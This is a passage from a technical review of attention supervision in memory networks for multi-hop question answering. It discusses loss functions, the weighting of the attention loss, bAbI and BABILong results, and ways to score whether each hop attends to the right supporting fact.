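| Attention loss at hop 1 | Loss | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, target on sentence 1 | 0.341 | +0.29 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Cross-entropy, half the target on each of 1 and 3 | 1.341 | −0.21 | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
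| Minus log of the total weight on 1 and 3 | 0.214 | +0.17 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Cross-entropy, target on sentence 1, sentence 3 left out | 0.240 | +0.21 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

With the whole target on sentence 1, the loss is −log 0.711 = 0.341, and training strengthens the choice the network has already made.

Splitting the target equally between the two facts gives a loss of 1.341. The gradient on sentence 1 is 0.711 − 0.5 = +0.211, so training takes weight away from the right sentence until both facts have a weight of 0.5. If both hops have this target, both learn to read the same even mixture, and the attention no longer shows which fact comes first. An equal target makes sense when a network has only one hop and must gather all the facts in it.

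The third loss uses only the total weight on the supporting facts, 0.711 + 0.096 = 0.807, and −log 0.807 is 0.214. It doesn't push weight off sentence 1, but it can reach zero without the network putting any weight on sentence 3. The push on each supporting fact is proportional to the weight that fact already has, so sentence 1 gets +0.17 and sentence 3 only +0.02. If hop 2 also starts with most of its weight on sentence 1, this loss will tend to keep it there. The total-weight loss is a better choice when any one of several sentences is enough, as when one sentence reports that Sandra saw the milk in the garden and another reports that Daniel did.

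The last row removes sentence 3 from the softmax inside the loss, so training neither rewards nor penalises attention to it at hop 1. Qiu and colleagues do the same with the other passages still to be retrieved, because retrieving any of them is progress. Hu and Ji keep them in, as in the first row, so that their retriever learns which passage comes next as well as which ones belong to the evidence. Hu and Ji's choice seems better for the football story, since hop 1 should attend most to sentence 1. When a question compares two birth dates, either can be retrieved first, so leaving out the other fact avoids penalising a valid order.

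### Assigning facts to hops

Giving each hop its own target requires the supporting passages to be in order. HotpotQA's labels are unordered, so for their basic method Hu and Ji used the order in which the passages appear. They also gave a language model, Qwen3-8B, each question and its answer, and had it choose the supporting passages and list them in reasoning order. It identified both passages for 77% of questions. A retriever trained on the model's labels found both for 88% of test questions, compared with 90% for one trained on human labels.

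Alternatively, training can consider every order. Let L(π) be the loss when the facts follow order π. Hu and Ji minimise a soft minimum over the orders:

L(soft) = −b log Σ exp(−L(π)/b)

The sum is over the orders, and b is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss favours the order that currently fits the network best. As b approaches zero, the loss approaches that order's loss.

If hop 1 in the football story keeps the weights above and hop 2 scores the four sentences 0, 0, 1 and 0, then hop 2 gives sentence 3 a weight of 0.475 and each of the others 0.175. The loss averaged over the two hops is 0.54 for the order "1, then 3" and 2.04 for "3, then 1". With b at 1, the first order gets 82% of the training signal and the second gets 18%. With b at 0.1, the first gets practically all of it.

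In Hu and Ji's experiments, the soft minimum did at least as well as a fixed order. It found the complete evidence for 90% of HotpotQA questions, the same as the fixed order, and for 69% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 67%. When they trained on HotpotQA and tested on MuSiQue, it found the complete evidence for 60% of questions, compared with 54%. However, an order can fit well early in training only because of how the network starts out. If a network initially attends most to the latest move, "3, then 1" would fit better on the football story, and the loss would reinforce that order. If the true order is known, there is little reason not to use it.

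The number of orders also grows quickly with the number of facts. Two facts have two orders, four have 24, and ten, as in a long counting story, have more than 3.6 million. Hu and Ji try every order for up to three facts and sample 12 orders for four or more.

When a network has more hops than a question has facts, the spare hops also need a target. The end-of-passes item provides one. Without such an item, the last fact can be the target again, so a three-hop network would read sentence 1, sentence 3 and sentence 3. The end-to-end network did something similar without labels on the milk question, when it used two hops on one fact.

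Hu and Ji decide when to stop using a small classifier, fitted after training, that predicts from the scores whether the evidence is complete. On MuSiQue, this method found all the supporting paragraphs for 65% of questions, compared with 67% when the right number of steps was given in advance. Always taking four paragraphs found them for 77%, but gave the answering model extra paragraphs to process.

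### Two directions and a little smoothing

Some attention losses use KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It has two directions:

KL(t‖p) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ/pᵢ)

KL(p‖t) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/tᵢ)

The KL divergence from target to model equals cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, which doesn't depend on the model, so it has the same gradient as cross-entropy. It is large when a supporting fact gets too little attention. The KL divergence from model to target is large when attention goes to sentences that have almost no weight in the target. It becomes infinite if the target is exactly zero for any sentence, because a softmax always gives every sentence some weight.

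The usual solution is smoothing, which takes a little of the target away from the supporting facts and spreads it over everything. Take the equal target on sentences 1 and 3 and spread a tenth of it over the four sentences. The target becomes 0.475, 0.025, 0.475 and 0.025. The two directions then disagree about which of these attention distributions is closer to it:

| Attention weights | KL(t‖p) | KL(p‖t) |
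|---|---|---|
| Nearly all on sentence 1 (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.54 | 0.64 |
| Even (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The target-to-model divergence, KL(t‖p), is lower for the even spread, which at least covers both facts. The model-to-target divergence, KL(p‖t), is lower when attention concentrates on one fact and misses the other. *Attend to Evidence* uses KL(p‖t) with a background smoothing of 0.1, and applies it only when the model's answer earned a reward. A memory network with one fact per hop has no second fact to miss, so the more important difference is training speed. The gradient of KL(p‖t) again contains the factor pᵢ. With 50 equally weighted sentences and a smoothed target on one of them, the gradient on the supporting fact's attention score has a magnitude of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for KL(t‖p).

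Smoothing is useful with cross-entropy too. If the target is exactly 1 on one sentence, raising that sentence's score always lowers the loss a little further, so training keeps widening the gap between it and the others. If a tenth of the target is spread evenly over all four sentences, the ideal weights are 0.925 for the labelled sentence and 0.025 for each of the others, and training stops widening the gap when the labelled sentence's score is 3.6 above the rest. Smoothing also limits the damage from a missing label, because an unlabelled sentence that gives the answer keeps some weight.

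How to spread the target weight depends on whether neighbouring items are related. Mi and colleagues gave some weight to the neighbours of each matching word, following a bell curve. With their best word matches, this lowered the error score from 13.24 to 13.04. Neighbouring words often belong to the same phrase, but in a story the line after "John picked up the football" may be about Mary, so it is safer to spread the weight evenly across the labelled facts. For speech, *Supervised Attention in Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2022) compares an even target over the whole stretch of a recording that matches a unit of speech with a target on the first, middle or last instant of that stretch.

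### How much the attention loss should count

Most systems add the two losses with a single weight λ:

L = L(answer) + λ·L(attention)

Published values of λ vary widely. Kumar and colleagues' final setting corresponds to a λ of 1, and *Attend to Evidence* uses 0.001. These values can't be carried over between systems because they depend on how each system sums or averages its losses. A loss summed over three hops is three times as large as the same loss averaged over them. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) divides λ by the number of attention heads, the parallel attention mechanisms in a transformer, so that supervising more heads doesn't automatically give the attention loss more weight.

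Liu and colleagues chose λ by translation quality on held-out data. They used 0.3 for a task with 1.8 million training sentences and 1 for a task with 30,000. It would make sense to give labels more weight when there are fewer examples to learn from, though two tasks are little evidence.

The value of λ matters most where the two losses disagree, for example because a label is wrong. Suppose a hop chooses between two sentences, A and B. The answer needs A, but the label marks B. Let p be the weight on A, and suppose that moving weight from B to A lowers the answer loss at a rate of 2 (an invented figure, held fixed to keep the sum simple). The gradient on A's score is then

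−2p(1 − p) + λp

Training settles where this is zero, at p = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.1, A still has a weight of 0.95, so the bad label has little effect. When λ is 1, the weight is 0.5, and the answer part receives an even mixture of the right sentence and the wrong one. When λ is 2 or more, A's weight is practically zero.

A λ that is too high should therefore cause errors first on questions with faulty labels. The network attends to exactly the sentences the label marks but gets the answer wrong, even on training questions. If someone reads these cases and finds that many of the labels omit a needed fact or include an unnecessary one, λ is probably too high for the quality of the labels.

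The typical symptom is that, on held-out questions, the attention loss keeps falling while the answer loss levels off or rises. This can happen even with perfect labels, because the two losses share parameters. In one version of the end-to-end network, hop 2 compares its query with the same vectors that hop 1 uses as content. A strong attention loss at hop 2 therefore also changes what hop 1 passes on, whether or not the change improves the answer.

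Both symptoms can have other causes, such as too little training data, so the simplest check is to train again with λ ten times smaller. If the answers improve and the attention still lands on the supporting facts, the first value was too high. Another option is to use the labels only early in training, as the speech recognition study does by setting the weight of the attention loss to zero halfway through. The answer loss alone then shapes the attention, which may drift away from the labelled facts again.

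## What supervision does to answer accuracy in memory networks

If labels mainly help attention early in training, they should raise accuracy most when a network has few training examples. The bAbI results published in 2015 and 2016 largely fit this expectation. With 1,000 training questions per type, networks trained with supporting-fact labels clearly did better than those trained on answers alone. With 10,000, the difference nearly disappeared, and on one of the hardest types it reversed. However, the best-known comparisons also changed other things, so the labels account for only part of each difference.

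### With 1,000 questions and with 10,000

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their end-to-end network, which learned from answers only, with the improved memory network of Weston and colleagues, which was trained with labelled supporting facts. The table shows the percentage of test questions each network got wrong.

| Question type | Labels, 1,000 | Answers only, 1,000 | Labels, 10,000 | Answers only, 10,000 |
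|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Three supporting facts | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Relations between two places | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Induction | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 51.8 |
| Positional reasoning | 35.0 | 40.4 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Path finding | 64.0 | 88.0 | 31.9 | 2.3 |
| Mean of all 20 types | 6.7 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

With 1,000 questions per type, the supervised network had a mean error of 6.7%. The best answer-only network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on all 20 types together had a mean error of 12.6% according to their text, though their results for the individual types average 12.4%. The supervised network fell short of 95% accuracy on 4 types, and the answer-only network on 11.

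Five question types account for nearly three-quarters of the gap. Three are two-fact questions, three-fact questions and path finding, where a network has to find several related sentences. The other two ask about relations, such as which room is north of which, or who gave the cake to whom. Relation questions need only one sentence, but they are difficult because the answer depends on word order. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words but have different answers.

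Labels don't help much with word order. On questions about relations between two places, a version of the supervised network that ignored word order reached 73% accuracy, and adding short word sequences raised this to 100%. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the answer-only network on these questions alone, it got 2.8% of them wrong, so its 13.4% error in the table seems to come mostly from training on all the question types together.

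The overall means have a similar problem, because the supervised mean error of 6.7% comes from training a separate network for each type. When Weston and colleagues trained one network on all the types, its mean error was about 8%. Separate answer-only networks had a mean error of 13.9%. The gap between supervised and answer-only networks is about 4 points with joint training and about 7 with separate training.

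Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested hard reading without the labels, using a rule in their place. The first sentence had to share a word with the question, and the second had to share one word with the first sentence and another with the answer. In the football story, the right pair satisfies the rule, because "John picked up the football" contains "football" and "John went to the kitchen" contains both "John" and "kitchen". But if John had also been in the kitchen earlier, a sentence describing that visit would satisfy the rule too.

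Increasing the number of questions per type from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the mean error with this rule only from 40.2% to 39.2%. This suggests that producing more automatic labels does little to make up for their poor quality when the same unreliable rule chooses all the sentences.

With 10,000 questions, the supervised network's lead shrank to one point, with a mean error of 3.2% against 4.2% for the answer-only network. That lead depended on a single question type, induction. In an induction question, the network might be told that Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, and then be asked what colour Greg is. The answer-only network got 51.8% of these wrong, but on the other 19 types its mean error was 1.7%, compared with 3.3% for the supervised network.

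Missing labels don't explain the failure on induction either, because some answer-only networks got less than 1% of induction questions wrong. The answer-only network in the 10,000 column was larger than the one in the 1,000 column and had an extra nonlinear step after each hop. The networks that succeeded on induction were smaller, lacked that step, and were trained with the softmax removed at first. They did much worse on path finding, so no answer-only version was best on every task.

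Weston and colleagues expected supervised accuracy to be an upper bound for answer-only training with the same kind of model. These results show that a different network with enough data can match supervised accuracy without supporting-fact labels. They don't contradict the expectation, because the two networks differ in how they read memory, represent sentences and compute an answer.

### Labels can't replace a missing hop

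The original supervised network always picked two sentences. On three-fact questions, the labels identified all three facts, but the network had no way to read the third. It reached 20% accuracy, little better than guessing among six places. Weston and colleagues then let the network choose how many sentences to read, and accuracy rose to 100%. On induction, which also needs three sentences, it rose from 27% to 100%. Both versions had labels and the same training questions, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

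More hops also helped networks trained only on answers. In the joint training of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the mean error fell from 25.8% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. However, training without labels does not require a network to attend to a different fact at each hop, and on three-fact questions the third hop brought no improvement. The error was 31.6% with two hops and 33.1% with three.

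Kumar and colleagues trained their dynamic memory network with labels and varied the number of passes. Its accuracy on three-fact questions was 16.7% with at most two passes, 64.7% with three and 95.2% with five. Accuracy on counting questions rose from 49.1% with two passes to 83.4% with three and 96.9% with five.

Surprisingly, three passes were not enough for three facts. An extra pass may let the network recover after picking a wrong sentence, but Kumar and colleagues don't test this explanation. It seems wise to allow more passes than the longest chain of supporting facts requires, and to try several limits before concluding that the labels don't work.

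### The dynamic memory network without its labels

With labels and 1,000 questions per type, the dynamic memory network had a mean accuracy of 93.6%, about the same as the improved memory network's 93.3%. It was better at counting (96.9% against 85%) and slightly worse on three-fact questions (95.2% against 100%). Kumar and colleagues suspect that long stories caused the lower three-fact score, because their network processes the whole story as one sequence of words.

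Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016), in *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, trained the same architecture without supporting-fact labels, using 10,000 questions per type. They then changed its components one after another and called the final version DMN+.

| Network | Labels | Questions per type | Passes | How it reads the story | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
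| Dynamic memory network | yes | 1,000 | up to 5 | as one sequence of words | 6.4% |
| Dynamic memory network | no | 10,000 | 3 | as one sequence of words | 11.8% |
| DMN+ | no | 10,000 | 3 | sentence by sentence, then links the sentences | 2.8% |

The original network did worse without labels, even though it trained on ten times as many questions. It got 36.0% of two-fact questions wrong without labels and 1.8% wrong with them. On yes/no questions, its error was 35.7% without labels and zero with them.

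The number of passes explains some of the gap. Even with labels, Kumar and colleagues' own network got 35.3% of three-fact questions wrong when they limited it to three passes, not far below the 42.2% for the network without labels. But three passes should be plenty for two-fact questions, and yes/no questions in bAbI have only one supporting fact, so the large differences on those types must have another cause.

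The original network's errors without labelled supporting facts seem to come mainly from the way it reads the story. It has to carry information from one supporting sentence through every word before the next. Xiong and colleagues replaced this design with one component that represents each sentence separately and another that passes information between sentences in both directions. That change alone reduced the mean error from 11.8% to 3.9%. The error fell to 0.1% on two-fact questions and to zero on yes/no questions.

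Two smaller changes brought the mean error down to 2.8%. One made the network use the order of the sentences it attends to, which lowered the error on three-fact questions from 19.0% to 9.2%. The other gave each pass its own parameters and a simpler way of updating the memory, which lowered the three-fact error further, to 1.1%.

Labels seem to have been compensating for a poor method of reading. A network that has trouble connecting distant sentences can still learn which ones to select if labels identify them. Once the network can connect them easily, the answers alone may be enough to train it. If so, labels help most when a network has a weakness that its designers haven't yet found or fixed.

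Xiong and colleagues report results for DMN+ only with 10,000 questions per type, so they don't show that it would work well without labels on a small dataset. They note that the lowest error rates of Sukhbaatar and colleagues were about three times as high with 1,000 questions as with 10,000. If the same ratio held for DMN+, its error with 1,000 questions would be about 8%, a little worse than the original network with labels. This rough estimate suggests that much of the success of DMN+ could come from the larger dataset.

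Like Sukhbaatar and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues trained ten times and kept the best run, which they chose by its error on held-out questions. This is a reasonable way to pick a network to use, but the published scores show the best result of ten attempts rather than the result to expect from one. If labels also make training more reliable, comparing only the best runs will not show that benefit.

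The most direct test of the labels is in a Stanford course report by Menghani. *Question Answering using Dynamic Memory Networks* trained one implementation of the dynamic memory network with and without them. The version trained with labels was more accurate on all 20 question types. But it reached 95% accuracy on only 8, whereas Kumar and colleagues' network did so on 18, so some of the benefit may be specific to a poorly tuned network. Although the labelled network usually selected the right sentences, many of its answers were wrong. Menghani suggests that the part that produces the answer needed more training or better settings.

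### Finding the facts and using them

To answer a question, a network has to find the supporting facts and then work out the answer from them. Attention supervision directly trains only the first step. In *Empirical Study on Deep Learning Models for QA* (2015), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at IBM measured how much accuracy depends on each step.

The experiment used a translation network with attention, which treats the story and question as a text to translate into an answer. In one setting, the network received only the question and the true supporting facts. In another, it received the whole story with markers around the supporting facts. In the third, it received the story without markers and had to find the facts itself. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly in each setting.

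| Question type | True facts only | Facts marked in the story | No marks | No marks, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 100 | 99.6 | 41.3 | 98.4 |
| Three supporting facts | 100 | 99.5 | 33.4 | 97.1 |
| Induction | 100 | 88.1 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| Positional reasoning | 64.2 | 58.0 | 64.6 | 89.5 |
| Path finding | 80.7 | 29.7 | 9.3 | 44.2 |
| Mean of all 20 types | 96.9 | 91.2 | 72.3 | 87.2 |

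With 1,000 questions per type, removing the markers lowered mean accuracy from 91.2% to 72.3%. Most of the network's mistakes without markers therefore came from failing to identify the relevant sentences. Even with the facts marked, the distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 points from the 96.9% reached with the true facts alone.

The test stories also contained the markers, whereas attention supervision provides labels only during training. The 91.2% is therefore an estimate of the accuracy this network could reach if it always found the supporting facts, and a network that learned to find them from labels would probably score lower.

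More training questions closed about four-fifths of the accuracy gap between marked and unmarked stories. On two-fact and three-fact questions, ten times the data was almost as good as markers. On induction questions, however, more data raised accuracy only from 42.7% to 52.7%, compared with 88.1% with markers. Because the better choice depends on the type of question, someone deciding whether to pay for labels or for more questions could compare both on a small sample.

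Labelling the supporting facts didn't help with positional reasoning. These stories have only two sentences, such as "The triangle is to the right of the blue square", so there is little to search. The difficulty is working out how the shapes are arranged, which the labels don't show. This is probably why the supervised memory network still got 35% of these questions wrong.

Yu and colleagues also trained the two parts of a memory network separately. The part that searches for supporting facts had a mean accuracy of 82.0%. The part that produces the answer reached only 76.0%, even though it received the true facts. The translation network reached 96.9% with the same input, so the memory network's answer part was failing to use some of the information in its input.

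When Yu and colleagues used the memory network's search part to supply facts to the translation network, mean accuracy was 81.2%. The better answer part could do little about facts the search had missed. On two-fact questions, for example, the search was right 66.4% of the time and the combined system 69.7%. Weston and colleagues' complete network had answered all the two-fact questions correctly, so Yu and colleagues' search part could probably have been better.

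### Why path finding resisted the labels

Path finding was the type that supervised networks found hardest. With labels and 1,000 questions, the improved memory network got 36% right and the dynamic memory network 34.5%. Here is part of an example from the bAbI paper:

1. The kitchen is north of the hallway.
2. The den is east of the hallway.
3. How do you go from the den to the kitchen?

The answer is "west, north". Both sentences are supporting facts, but neither contains the word "west". The network has to infer that if the den is east of the hallway, going from the den to the hallway means going west, and it has to give the two directions in the right order. Labels identify the supporting sentences but don't show how to reverse a direction.

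Much of the difficulty lies in this last step, as the IBM results show. When Yu and colleagues provided only the true facts, the memory network's answer part answered only 24.6% of path-finding questions correctly. The translation network answered 80.7% correctly, and a Neural Turing Machine, which can write to its memory as well as read from it, answered all of them correctly. The two sentences were therefore enough to find the answer if the network could do the necessary computation.

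Finding the sentences was also hard, because the memory network picks one sentence at a time and can't go back. If the den also has a bedroom to its south, the first hop may pick the sentence about the bedroom, which leads away from the kitchen. Weston and colleagues concluded that path finding needs a general search procedure, which their network lacked. They also tested an older kind of classifier that scores whole sets of sentences together. It reached 49% on path finding but did worse on average than the improved memory network.

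DMN+ had no labels and made no errors on path finding. The original dynamic memory network also made none when Xiong and colleagues trained it without labels on 10,000 questions. The new design therefore can't be what solved path finding, although Xiong and colleagues think that its new way of linking sentences probably helped. Kumar and colleagues' version of the original network had labels and could make more passes, so it most likely scored low because it had only 1,000 questions.

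Path finding might need so much data because its steps can combine in many ways. Each step uses a sentence with one of four directions, and the traveller can follow it forwards or backwards, which makes eight cases. Two steps give roughly 64 combinations at most. A training set of 1,000 questions contains about 16 examples of each, and one of 10,000 contains about 156. A network with the relations between directions built in would not need to see every combination, but these networks start without even the information that west is the opposite of east.

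With 10,000 training questions, the supervised memory network got 68% of path-finding answers right. The end-to-end network got only about a third right without the extra nonlinear step, while the larger version with that step got 97.7%. Path finding apparently requires both enough examples and a network that can combine two directions nonlinearly.

These results don't show that labels did harm, because the studies don't include a dynamic memory network trained with labels on 10,000 questions. Such a network might also have solved path finding.

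### The same stories inside a book

Current language models answer bAbI questions without training on bAbI's supporting-fact labels. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) makes the questions harder by spreading the sentences of each story through the text of old books. Testers can make the inputs any length up to millions of tokens, the word pieces that language models read.

The language models of 2024 had trouble with some of the stories even before the book text was added. Their median accuracy was 99% on single-fact questions, 64% on two-fact questions, 38% on three-fact questions and 28% on counting. The supervised memory network of 2015 answered all the two-fact and three-fact questions correctly, but it trained on 1,000 questions of each type, whereas the language models had only instructions and a few examples.

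When the book text was included, every language model that Kuratov and colleagues tested fell below 85% on two-fact questions. They also tried retrieval, in which a separate program gives the model only the sentences most similar to the question. Retrieval reached about 60% on single-fact questions but did worse than guessing on two- and three-fact questions. The program can miss sentences that only a second hop would find, such as the one about where Mary went after taking the milk.

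Small models trained on the task did far better. Kuratov and colleagues tested the recurrent memory transformer, which reads a text in segments and carries a few memory vectors from each segment to the next. The model used a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters and was trained on 10,000 examples of each question type, with texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. On single-fact questions, it still worked well on texts of 10 million tokens, and a later variant worked at 50 million. However, bAbI uses so few names and objects that a trained model can learn to recognise its sentences by their vocabulary, which makes the book text much easier to ignore than irrelevant text in most real documents.

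The newest results come from *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), which tested two ways of reading texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, using 550 questions of ten types. The model either received the text directly or had it in a file, where it could search for words and open short passages around the matches.

| Model | Text given directly | Model searches the text |
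|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 94.0% |

This kind of search resembles the hops of a memory network because each result can guide the next search. In Kuratov and colleagues' retrieval test, the program used only the question to select sentences, so it had no second step. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also tested simple word-matching retrieval on 200 BABILong questions. All three models scored higher with the full text than with the retrieved passages, though the margins of error overlapped.

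The gain from searching may look larger than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 can take in only 200,000 tokens at once, so the longest texts would not have fitted. In Belcak and colleagues' direct-reading runs, the input averaged about 131,000 tokens per question for Claude Opus 4.5 and 126,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, which is low for texts of up to 1 million tokens. Some of the answers may therefore be wrong because the model never received part of the text.

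Even a score of 94% leaves some of bAbI untested, because BABILong usually uses only the first ten of bAbI's 20 question types. These exclude induction, positional reasoning and path finding, which accounted for most of the remaining errors of the supervised memory network, the end-to-end network and DMN+ when each was trained on 10,000 questions per type.

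## Checking whether each hop lands on the right fact

A network's answer accuracy doesn't show which sentences it attended to. bAbI lists the supporting facts for both its training and test questions, so anyone with a trained network can compare its attention with these labels. The measured agreement depends heavily on how the attention is scored.

### Three scores for one network

The most lenient score is the average weight that each hop puts on the correct fact. Top-choice accuracy is stricter and is the share of hops where the correct fact gets the highest weight. Chain accuracy is the share of questions where the top choice is correct at every hop.

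Suppose a two-hop network answers five questions like the football question, with the invented attention weights below. When a weight is under 0.5, a single distractor receives the rest.

| Question | Hop 1: weight on the first fact | Hop 2: weight on the second fact | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | wrong | right |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 | wrong | right |
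| 4 | 0.85 | 0.45 | wrong | right |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | wrong | wrong |

At each hop, the right fact gets an average weight of 0.70 and is the top choice on three of the five questions (60%). But the top choice is right at both hops only on question 1, so chain accuracy is 20%. Answer accuracy is 80%.

Chain accuracy is so low because the two hops fail on different questions. If they had failed on the same two questions, it would have been 60%. When the hops are right at rates a and b, chain accuracy is at most the smaller rate and at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If the mistakes are independent, it is a × b, which here is 36%. Chain accuracy can fall further with more hops. Three hops that are each right 80% of the time can have a chain accuracy from 40% to 80%, and it would be 51% if their mistakes were independent.

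The score also depends on how the rule treats repeated facts and their order. If a hop gets credit for attending to any supporting fact, a network that attends to "John picked up the football" twice gets full marks without attending to the fact about where John went. If the rule accepts only one order, it penalises a network that attends to two birth dates in the other order, even though the order doesn't affect the comparison. A network with more hops than supporting facts needs a further rule, such as merging repeated choices. Without one, the three-hop network that attended to one fact twice on the milk question would fail.

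Studies of questions about images sometimes use more lenient scoring rules. *Found a Reason for me?* (2021) uses the highest overlap between the attended and labelled regions across all reasoning steps. This shows whether a system ever attended to the right place, but it ignores order, and extra steps can raise the score by chance. If each of four steps had an independent 30% chance of hitting the region, at least one would hit it 76% of the time. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) criticises earlier attention supervision for images because it treated attention as a single output and ignored the intermediate steps. Its own method trains attention throughout the reasoning process.

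### Right answers with wrong chains

In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) measured the accuracy of both the answers and the chains of supporting facts on bAbI. They trained end-to-end memory networks on answers only, with 1,000 questions per question type, and left out the types that need a single fact. The network had two hops for two-fact questions and three for three-fact questions.

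They compared it with two models that choose the whole chain at once, whereas an ordinary memory network sets its weights at hop 1 before hop 2 begins. Structured attention scores every possible sequence of facts and takes one softmax over all of them. With 25 sentences and three hops there are 15,625 sequences, but a standard algorithm computes the necessary sums without listing them.

One structured model, the binary conditional random field (CRF), scores how well each fact matches the question and how well neighbouring facts in the sequence match each other, so "John picked up the football" and "John went to the kitchen" can score well as a pair. The other, the unary CRF, doesn't score pairs. Its query for the second hop comes from the question alone, so finding John at the first hop can't guide the second.

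The table shows the percentage of questions with the right answer and the percentage with the right chain.

| Question type | Memory network: answer | Memory network: chain | Binary CRF: answer | Binary CRF: chain | Unary CRF: answer | Unary CRF: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 87.3 | 46.8 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 43.5 | 22.3 |
| Three supporting facts | 52.6 | 1.4 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
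| Time reasoning | 99.9 | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.5 | 30.2 |
| Deduction | 100.0 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 51.4 |
| Induction | 97.1 | 91.0 | 97.9 | 85.6 | 98.0 | 41.4 |
| Positional reasoning | 61.1 | 23.9 | 60.6 | 49.6 | 59.7 | 10.5 |
| Size reasoning | 86.4 | 3.3 | 92.2 | 3.9 | 92.0 | 1.4 |
| Path finding | 21.3 | 10.2 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 24.3 | 7.8 |

Kim and colleagues' second measure, supporting fact selection accuracy, scores whole chains of facts. The model's most probable sequence has to match the labelled sequence exactly, so a chain with two right facts out of three gets no credit. The 1.4% on three-fact questions therefore doesn't mean that the network almost never found a supporting fact.

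The two measures also come from different sets of runs. Kim and colleagues trained each model 20 times. The answer figure comes from the run that did best on held-out questions, whereas the chain figure is an average over the ten best runs. The best run might have had much better chains than the average, so the 40.5-point gap on two-fact questions doesn't measure exactly how often right answers came with wrong chains. On three-fact questions, the different sets of runs can't explain the gap, because if ten runs average 1.4%, none of them can be above 14%, which is still far below the answer figure of 52.6%.

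On two-fact questions, the binary CRF had the right chain far more often than the memory network, yet its answers were slightly worse. Over all the types tested, both models answered about 81% of questions correctly. The binary CRF's average chain score was 53.7%, and the memory network's was about 37%. (The paper prints 39.6% for the memory network, but its own figures for the individual types average 36.7%.)

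Part of the binary CRF's advantage may come from a rule against choosing the same fact twice in a row. In positional reasoning, each story has only two sentences, and both are supporting facts. Choosing at random over two hops would give the right sequence a quarter of the time, or half the time if repeats are banned. The memory network scored 23.9% and the binary CRF 49.6%, close to these chance rates, so the doubling is not evidence of better reasoning.

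Reading order may explain some of the very low scores. A size-reasoning question might ask whether a suitcase fits in a box of chocolates, given that the suitcase is bigger than a chest and the chest is bigger than the box. A network can start from either fact, but only one order counts as correct under an exact-sequence score. A second score that ignores order would help distinguish networks that read the right facts in reverse from those that read the wrong facts.

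According to Kim and colleagues, many of the answers are right because it is often enough to select only the last fact, or only the first. In the five-question example, the network could get questions 2 and 3 right this way. Its first hop lands on a distractor, but its second lands on the sentence that contains the answer word.

In question 4, the distractor has the most weight at hop 2, but the right sentence still has a weight of 0.45, so soft reading passes on some of its content. A score based only on the top choice does not count this contribution.

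The chosen sentence may also contain the right word by coincidence. In one story from Kumar and colleagues, the question is where Mary was before the bedroom, and the answer is the cinema. Bill went to the cinema too, so a network that attends to the sentence about Bill can answer correctly from the wrong fact.

A correct chain can also be weak evidence. In an induction example from Kim and colleagues, the binary CRF's most probable sequence was correct, but its probability was only 0.056, against 0.036 for the runner-up. Chain accuracy treats this as a full success, just as it would if the probability were 0.99. Reporting the labelled chain's probability next to chain accuracy would show the difference. For an ordinary memory network, this probability is the product of the weights along the chain, which for the football story is 0.81 × 0.76, or about 0.62.

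Supervising attention during training can also improve its agreement with human attention while answer accuracy falls. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) measured both in systems that answer questions about images, and reported one such case, in which accuracy fell by 2%.

### What attention pictures can show

Many papers show attention on a few questions instead of reporting a score over the whole test set. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their network without supporting-fact labels and printed an example of its attention for each of the 20 bAbI task types. Some of the examples are very clear. In the induction example, Greg is a frog, Brian is a frog and Brian is yellow, and the question is what colour Greg is. The first hop puts 0.76 of its weight on Greg being a frog, the second puts 0.98 on Brian being a frog, and the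 third puts 1.00 on Brian being yellow.

Pictures of failures can be even more useful. In the path-finding example, the way from the kitchen to the bedroom is south and then west, through the garden. The network answered "north, north". At all three hops, it put its full weight on a sentence about the hallway, which isn't on the route, so the attention clearly failed. In the positional-reasoning example, the network also gave the wrong answer, but the story contained only supporting facts, so all the network's weight was on them. The fault must lie in how it represented or combined those facts.

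The picture of the size-reasoning example leaves out most of the first hop's attention. The weights on the five printed sentences add up to only 0.21, although softmax weights always sum to one. The rest may have gone to the empty memory slots used as padding. Such pictures should show those slots too, because a hop that attends mainly to padding uses little of the story.

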